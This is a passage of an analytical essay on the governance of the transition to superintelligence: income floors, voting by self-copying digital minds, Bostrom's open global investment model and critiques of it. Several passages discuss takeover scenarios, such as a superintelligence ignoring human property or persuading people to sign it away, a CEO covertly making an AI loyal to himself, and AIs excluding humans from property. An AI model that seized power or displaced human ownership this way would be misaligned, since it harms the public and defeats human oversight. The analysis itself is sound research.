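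Bostrom and colleagues imagine a guaranteed income of $40,000 a year. For their population of 7.6 billion, it would cost about $304 trillion, or 5 per cent of a world economy of about $6 quadrillion. That economy is 75 times the output of 2017 at market exchange rates, which the table uses, or about 50 times after adjusting for price differences between countries. The table's last two columns assume that Ana, Ben, Carla and Dan receive 50, 30, 15 and 5 per cent of all income, pay tax at the same rate and get equal amounts back.

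| World output compared with 2017 | Tax needed for $40,000 each | Ana's share afterwards | Dan's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 375% (impossible) | – | – |
| 10 times | 38% | 41% | 12.5% |
| 75 times | 5% | 49% | 6% |
| 750 times | 0.5% | 50% | 5% |

A generous floor barely changes the distribution if growth is large enough. With only tenfold growth, which would still be a great success, Ana loses almost a fifth of her share, so she has much more reason to resist. In 2017, a 5 per cent tax would have given each person only about $530 a year.

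The chapter's target requires about six doublings of the economy, which would take 210 years at the past century's rate of one every 35 years, or six years at a rate of one a year. A government that promised the full income at the start of the transition might have to tax heavily at first or raise the payment in stages. If it announced the schedule early, owners could plan around it, and clause (i) protects that kind of reliance.

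Growth makes it easier for owners to afford generosity but doesn't ensure that they will give. Bostrom and colleagues point out that 5 per cent is half the average rate at which the ten richest Americans give to charity. But donors can stop giving, and a tax works only if the state is able to collect it. If automated security freed the owners from depending on anyone else's labour or loyalty, the public might have no way to make them pay.

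In a footnote, Bostrom and colleagues give two ways to secure epsilon-magnanimity: many actors with different values could each keep some influence, or one extremely powerful actor could happen to be generous. One generous owner of the whole world would therefore satisfy epsilon-magnanimity while violating continuity as badly as possible, but relying on one would be risky. If any given owner has a 10 per cent chance of caring nothing for others, then with one owner there is a 10 per cent chance that everyone else gets nothing. With ten equal owners whose attitudes are independent, the chance that all ten are indifferent is one in ten billion. If output had grown 750-fold, a single generous owner among them could pay for the $40,000 income with 5 per cent of their own tenth. Real owners influence one another, so the odds would be worse, but limits on concentration would still make a minimum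 of generosity more likely.

### Voters who can copy themselves

These calculations all assume a fixed number of people. Digital minds could multiply as fast as the hardware allowed, which is partly why Bostrom and colleagues want societies to coordinate the creation of new beings. If a country of 100 million voters gave the vote to one digital mind and its copies, and their number doubled every day, there would be 134 million of them after 27 days, enough to outvote everyone else. This would shift the distribution of power without any change to the constitution.

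Bostrom and colleagues see three options for a democracy:

- It can deny equal votes to some persons, including digital minds that function and experience the world just as humans do.
- It can restrict the creation of new persons who would qualify to vote.
- It can accept that voting power will go to those who are able and willing to pay for copies.

Paying for votes in this way would be wasteful and unequal, and would clearly violate continuity. Restricting the creation of new people preserves "one person, one vote" but limits reproductive freedom.

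One alternative to equal votes is to make votes hereditary. A voter who created a new eligible being would divide the vote with it, so the 134 million copies would share one vote and copying would gain no extra votes. The same rule would apply to children. A couple with three children born under the new system would eventually have two votes among five people, or 0.4 each, while a childless couple would keep a full vote each. This changes a basic rule of democracy to preserve shares of power, and it would preserve them between family lines indefinitely. Robin Hanson's alternative would give more voting power to minds that run on faster computers. That discourages people from running crowds of slow, cheap copies, but it favours those who can afford faster computers.

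In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Carl Shulman and Bostrom, his colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, test the fairness of such rules by asking whether we would accept them for humans with the same abilities. They expect that if people could duplicate themselves at will, constitutions would stop elections from going to whoever could afford the most clones, perhaps by making the creator share a vote with the copies. A similar rule for digital minds would then not discriminate against them for being digital. Bostrom and Shulman later wrote that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, societies must either modify one person, one vote or regulate their production. They would also consider limiting the political power of illegally made copies.

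Copying threatens the guaranteed income in the same way. If digital minds had an equal claim to the $304 trillion, and one of them copied itself so that its numbers doubled daily, the payment would fall from $40,000 to about $19,000 after 33 days and to about $275 after 40. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that creators could post a bond large enough to cover their offspring's needs, or that governments could issue a limited number of permits. Universal benefit therefore depends on population policy, and both require new rules.

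Digital minds may also have strong moral claims, since many of them could derive far more well-being from a given resource than a human can. Shulman and Bostrom consider a compromise that leaves humans 0.01 per cent of all resources and gives digital minds the rest. Total resources would have to grow 10,000-fold for humans to be as rich as they are now, but Shulman and Bostrom expect far more growth than that. Bostrom and Shulman also raise the possibility of a much larger minimum for existing humanity, such as 10 per cent of accessible resources, broadly distributed. Under either arrangement, humans could keep their places relative to one another and become extremely rich, while most of the world's wealth passed to minds that do not yet exist.

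## Would existing property rights and institutions deliver continuity?

Bostrom's working paper *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) is the fullest later attempt by any of the three authors to rely on existing institutions. In the open global investment (OGI) model, companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), investors from all over the world own them, and governments regulate what the companies may build and sell. Bostrom does not cite the 2020 chapter or mention continuity as an aim, so linking the two is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because he describes OGI as "basically the status quo" and hopes that it would reduce conflict on the way to superintelligence.

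### How open global investment would work

In Bostrom's main example, one US company leads the field and sells shares to individuals, pension funds and foreign states, perhaps with a limit of 20 per cent for any single country. The US government can block products it considers unsafe, but it promises not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell. The company makes these promises harder to break by keeping some data centres abroad. Foreign governments might also hold cryptographic keys to the US data centres, so that the centres would shut down if too many of those governments withdrew approval. In another version, several companies compete, which is closer to the present situation.

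Broad ownership is supposed to give the owners a reason to defend it. Politicians and business leaders who own shares have a personal reason to oppose expropriation, and rival states can buy into the project instead of racing against it or sabotaging it. Bostrom compares this to multinationals that bring in prominent local families as co-investors when they build in countries with unreliable courts.

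A rough calculation suggests that larger stakes would restrain a faction that doubts it would win, but not one that controls a superintelligence and is almost certain to win. Suppose a faction owns 20 per cent of the company and could try to seize the rest, but would be left with 1 per cent if it failed. With the logarithmic utility used in the earlier examples, it should try only if it is more than 65 per cent sure of success. If it owned 5 per cent, a 35 per cent chance would be enough.

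Bostrom does not expect OGI to solve that problem. He intends it mainly for a stage between now and full superintelligence, after which people may have to rethink governance with the help of AI advisers. This fits the 2020 definition quite well, since continuity also concerns the path to superintelligence.

He prefers property law to treaties as a foundation. The United States promised Britain full cooperation on atomic energy after the Second World War, then cut it off in 1946, once the joint project had succeeded. Congress can override a treaty with a later statute, whereas the Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes property, including foreigners' property. But compensation can come too late to help an investor in a transition lasting a few years. The US military seized the Black Hills from the Sioux in 1876–77, and the Supreme Court ruled this an illegal taking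 only in 1980.

### Who would own the companies

Bostrom argues that OGI would distribute gains and influence more equally than a project owned by the US government. Such a project would exclude the 95.8 per cent of humanity who live elsewhere. Even if all Americans had equal stakes in it, the world Gini coefficient for those stakes would be about 0.96, compared with the 0.90 to 0.92 he estimates for world stock ownership.

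The 0.96 is correct on his assumptions, but the other figure, which he reaches by adding a little to the 0.89 coefficient for world wealth, is probably too low. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) puts the coefficient within the United States at 0.75 for wealth but "well over 0.9" for publicly traded stocks. If inequality within other countries is about as high, differences between countries can only raise the world figure.

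The answer also depends on how many people own shares. Suppose the richest 1 per cent of the world's people held 54 per cent of all shares, as the richest 1 per cent of Americans do in their own country, and a further 19 per cent split the rest equally. The Gini coefficient would be 0.90. If only a further 9 per cent split the rest, it would be 0.94. If the top 1 per cent then held 70 per cent of the shares, it would be 0.96, the same as for the US project. The advantage Bostrom sees could therefore be small or absent.

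Another measure reverses his ranking:

| Measure | US project, equal stakes for all Americans | World stock ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.96 | 0.90–0.92 (Bostrom's estimate) |
| Share held by the top 1% of the world's people | 24% | probably half or more |

The US project leaves out more people, but equal stakes would prevent a small group from holding most of it. Bostrom reasonably replies that it is optimistic to assume equal stakes. Even Vice President Harry Truman did not know about the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, until Franklin Roosevelt died. OGI also spreads gains through taxes in many countries, and neither coefficient includes those gains.

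Profits can also be widely shared while control stays with a few people. Bostrom imagines ordinary shares with one vote each and founders' shares with 1,000. If founders' shares made up 1 per cent of the total, the founders would have 91 per cent of the votes. He offers the numbers only as an illustration and would like votes to be widely spread too, but founders have an obvious reason to prefer a structure that keeps them in control.

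Access to shares has improved since he wrote. In June 2025, anyone with a brokerage account could buy shares in Alphabet or Meta, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private. Large institutions from friendly countries could probably negotiate a purchase, while small investors could only buy shares in listed companies that owned part of these firms. Anthropic joined the Nasdaq in November 2026 after raising $81.3 billion, beating the record of $75 billion that SpaceX had set in June (CBS News, *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history*, 2026). Small investors could buy up to 20 per cent of the shares on offer, according to Revell (*Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026). Index funds should eventually bring the shares into ordinary Americans' retirement accounts, according to Revell's *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (2026).

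This is a real but modest step towards OGI. Twenty per cent of the offering comes to about $16 billion, or $2 for each person on Earth. The public also got access late. In a comment on Bostrom's paper, the computer scientist Wei Dai recalled turning down an invitation to invest in Anthropic at a valuation of $1 billion. By August 2025 Anthropic was planning to raise money at $170 billion, and ordinary investors still could not buy its shares.

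### Property without power

The critics discussed below were writing about related ideas, not the 2020 chapter. Their objections apply to continuity to the extent that it depends on existing law and ownership.

*On Owning Galaxies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the expectation that shares in AI companies will one day be worth moons and galaxies. It describes property rights as entries in government databases that last only while someone powerful enforces them. The Spanish took the Aztecs' gold even though the Aztecs owned it. A superintelligence with its own goals could ignore human ownership or persuade people to sign their property away. A chief executive who had secretly made the AI loyal to himself would be unlikely to resign because the board had a legal right to dismiss him. Even a benevolent AI might see no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that happened to exist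 when it took charge.

The writer Scott Alexander replied that property might survive if AI systems continue to follow a specification, a company's document on how its models should behave. He expects these documents to keep requiring AI systems to serve users, obey national law and defer to a corporate board, perhaps with government members. Policymakers could then ask a law-abiding superintelligence for advice, and new institutions would develop from existing ones. Rich and powerful people would want to preserve the current order, and nobody else would have time to replace it.

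A chief executive who wanted to take over would have to replace his safety researchers with people who are both loyal and extremely competent. They would have to spend months changing the company's models without anyone alerting the government, and the company would need a lead that no rival could overcome. Alexander thinks this would be hard, partly because several of OpenAI's safety teams have left, criticised its chief executive and founded competitors.

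Other commenters on the post were not persuaded. One pointed out that Stalin took over the Soviet Union largely by appointing loyal people to key positions. Another asked whether a whole company, rather than its chief executive, might turn its AI against everyone else's interests. The post's author doubted that companies could make a superintelligence want to follow a document written for chatbots.

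Alexander's claim is also limited. He defends the survival of property as one possibility among many, and in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* he calls rule by oligarchs a "tiny shoreline of possibilities" between annihilation and abundance. He refers sceptics to the scenario *AI 2027*, which includes an ending where money and fortunes survive but the richest tycoons rank below "the tiny circle of people who actually control the AIs". Property law would remain in force there while power changed hands, so even a favourable outcome could satisfy continuity of rules but fail badly on continuity of shares.

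Guive Assadi suggests giving the AI systems themselves a stake. In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he argues that AIs with property rights would come to depend on the property system and would not want to undermine it by robbing or killing humans, since an AI might fear being the next victim. His argument resembles Bostrom's for letting politicians and foreign states buy shares.

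*On Owning Galaxies* objects that AIs could respect one another's property and still exclude humans, much as people make contracts without consulting dogs. Assadi's proposal therefore works only if AIs cannot easily draw a line between themselves and humans. *dos capital* argues that if AIs can own capital, they will earn the best returns and end up controlling all of it. Humans might keep everything they legally owned and still become an insignificant part of the economy.

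### Institutions without influence

People could lose influence even if nobody seized power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states serve people fairly well because they depend on people. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and firms need workers, who spend their wages as consumers. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, competition will push firms and states to use it. People will then influence events mainly through voting and the market, and both may become less effective.

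In the milder case they describe, people are safe and prosperous, and elections still take place. But politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Voters cannot follow the reasoning, and officials use one AI system to check another. Protest achieves little because automated police can anticipate it, and no human officers are left to refuse an order. A citizen would see the same parliament and courts as before. This would meet the requirement for orderly institutions in the first clause of continuity, but most people would have lost most of their power.

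Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so have less reason to listen to their citizens. Goldstein and Salib reply in *Liberalism Forever* that the comparison fails because rentier states, in the original theory, get their income from abroad and need only a few people to collect it. A government that taxed privately owned AI would still depend on the owners, who could refuse to pay or stop production. Norway also has large natural resources, but its government relies on voters and private firms and remains responsive to its people.

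Goldstein and Salib also expect voters to demand redistribution as AI displaces workers. If people receive a large share of income through taxes and transfers, they remain the economy's main customers, and firms continue to make what they want. An elected leader has to satisfy a majority, and it is cheaper to do that with public services than with private favours.

Their reply assumes that elections still decide who governs, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. A state with a fully automated army might need neither the owners' cooperation nor the workers'. Even if it needed the owners, it would depend on a few people rather than on the public. Goldstein and Salib answer that redistribution would spread ownership more widely, which is plausible only if voters secure it while they still have leverage. They admit that elites would have less reason to share if the risk of revolution fell to zero,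 but they think new weapons might make ordinary citizens more dangerous to their rulers. Trammell and Patel similarly suggest that people could keep political power by being able to destroy things. That is an alarming basis for democracy, and it conflicts with the chapter's aim of containing cheap doomsday devices.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. A society that noticed the loss might slow the technology down. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make this difficult, because the companies that gain from automation can use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion.

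Goldstein and Salib say that governments may have to update liberal institutions "radically" to include AIs. A constitution might deny the vote to AIs that merely do their owners' bidding, cap the total vote of independent AIs, or require some random variation in the political views of new ones, so that nobody could manufacture a majority. They want many of these rules to be hard for an ordinary majority to change. On their account, continuity would come from keeping markets and elections through extensive legal reform.

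Their defence of democracy also conflicts with OGI. Goldstein and Salib take confidence from the fact that if one private company owned all AI labour, voters could easily expropriate it and share the proceeds. Bostrom wants to make expropriation as difficult and costly as possible. These barriers would reassure investors before the transition, but they could later deprive the public of its strongest remedy against a company that had become too powerful.

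### Lawful concentration

Ownership could become extremely unequal even if property law holds and elections still matter. Trammell and Patel start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. Extra tools are of little use without more workers to use them, so when owners accumulated more capital, its returns fell and wages rose. Once robots can use the tools, this correction disappears, and eventually almost all income goes to owners of capital.

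The US Gini coefficient for income, before redistribution, is 0.42. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, it would rise to about 0.75, the coefficient for wealth. But the mix varies. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and 42 per cent of Americans own no stocks. Trammell and Patel suggest that the income coefficient could reach 0.95. The highest recorded in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

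Suppose that, in the earlier example of four people, Dan's 5 units are a house that keeps its value, while the other 95 units are shares that grow 50-fold. Dan's part of the total falls from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent, although he has lost nothing. Differences in returns would also widen the gap between owners. If one family's wealth grew by 30 per cent a year and another's by 25 per cent, the ratio of the first family's wealth to the second's would grow about sevenfold in 50 years.

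Goldstein and Salib are less worried, because Marx also predicted that early owners would keep everything, and they did not. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous advantages in oil and steel, yet neither of their companies dominates its market today. Trade moved resources to people who could use them better, and governments broke up Standard Oil. This history is reasonable evidence against permanent monopolies but weaker evidence about the distribution of wealth, since wages rose during industrialisation for a reason that Trammell and Patel expect to disappear. Their argument requires only that some owners save more or invest better than others for a long time, even if none has a monopoly.

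Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, singles out their claims that labour's share of income will go to zero and that a global progressive tax on capital is then essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. The prediction about labour may be wrong, in which case the tax matters much less. Goldstein and Salib point out that people may keep paying extra for human work. Wages could also rise if AI systems had so much valuable work to do that it was more profitable to leave some jobs to humans. But wages could fall below subsistence if AI competed with people for scarce land and energy.

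The tax would be difficult to collect in any case, because owners can move capital by building their next factory in another country. Trammell and Patel estimate that an investor who redirected profits from a high-tax country to a low-tax one would take about a decade to have twice as much capital in the low-tax country if the return were 5 per cent a year, but only a year if it were 100 per cent. A country that attracted capital this way might soon have a larger economy than the countries that wanted to punish it.

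OGI allows some redistribution. Bostrom suggests, for example, an additional 10 per cent tax on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion, but he considers rates close to 100 per cent confiscatory and incompatible with the model. Trammell and Patel also want small investors to have better access to fast-growing companies, which is close to Bostrom's aim. Wider access would help people with savings, but about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and they cannot buy shares.

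Wei Dai thinks the founders and early investors of AI companies have made human extinction more likely, and objects that OGI would legitimise an enormous reward for it. Bostrom replied that society should be reluctant to confiscate, after the fact, what people earned under the existing rules, and that blame may be a better response than expropriation. His answer appeals to people's reliance on the law, which the first clause of continuity is meant to protect. The same argument is much weaker against a windfall tax passed in advance, like the one in the earlier example.

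### Consent

A fair and stable outcome might be illegitimate if the people it affects had no say in it. One commenter on Bostrom's paper argued that most of humanity does not want superintelligence and has not consented to the risk. Bostrom answered that he was comparing ways to develop AGI, not arguing that anyone should develop it. He also concedes that some countries might see a joint project between governments as more legitimate than a foreign company. The twelve desiderata do not settle the matter, because those on process include wise, informed and decisive leadership but do not explicitly require that the public authorise the leaders.

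OGI gives votes to shareholders, so people without savings have none. Bostrom suggests that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for them and decide democratically how to vote. If a fund bought 5 per cent of the voting shares for the poorest half of humanity, those four billion people would have a quarter of the votes that one rich country could hold under the 20 per cent limit.
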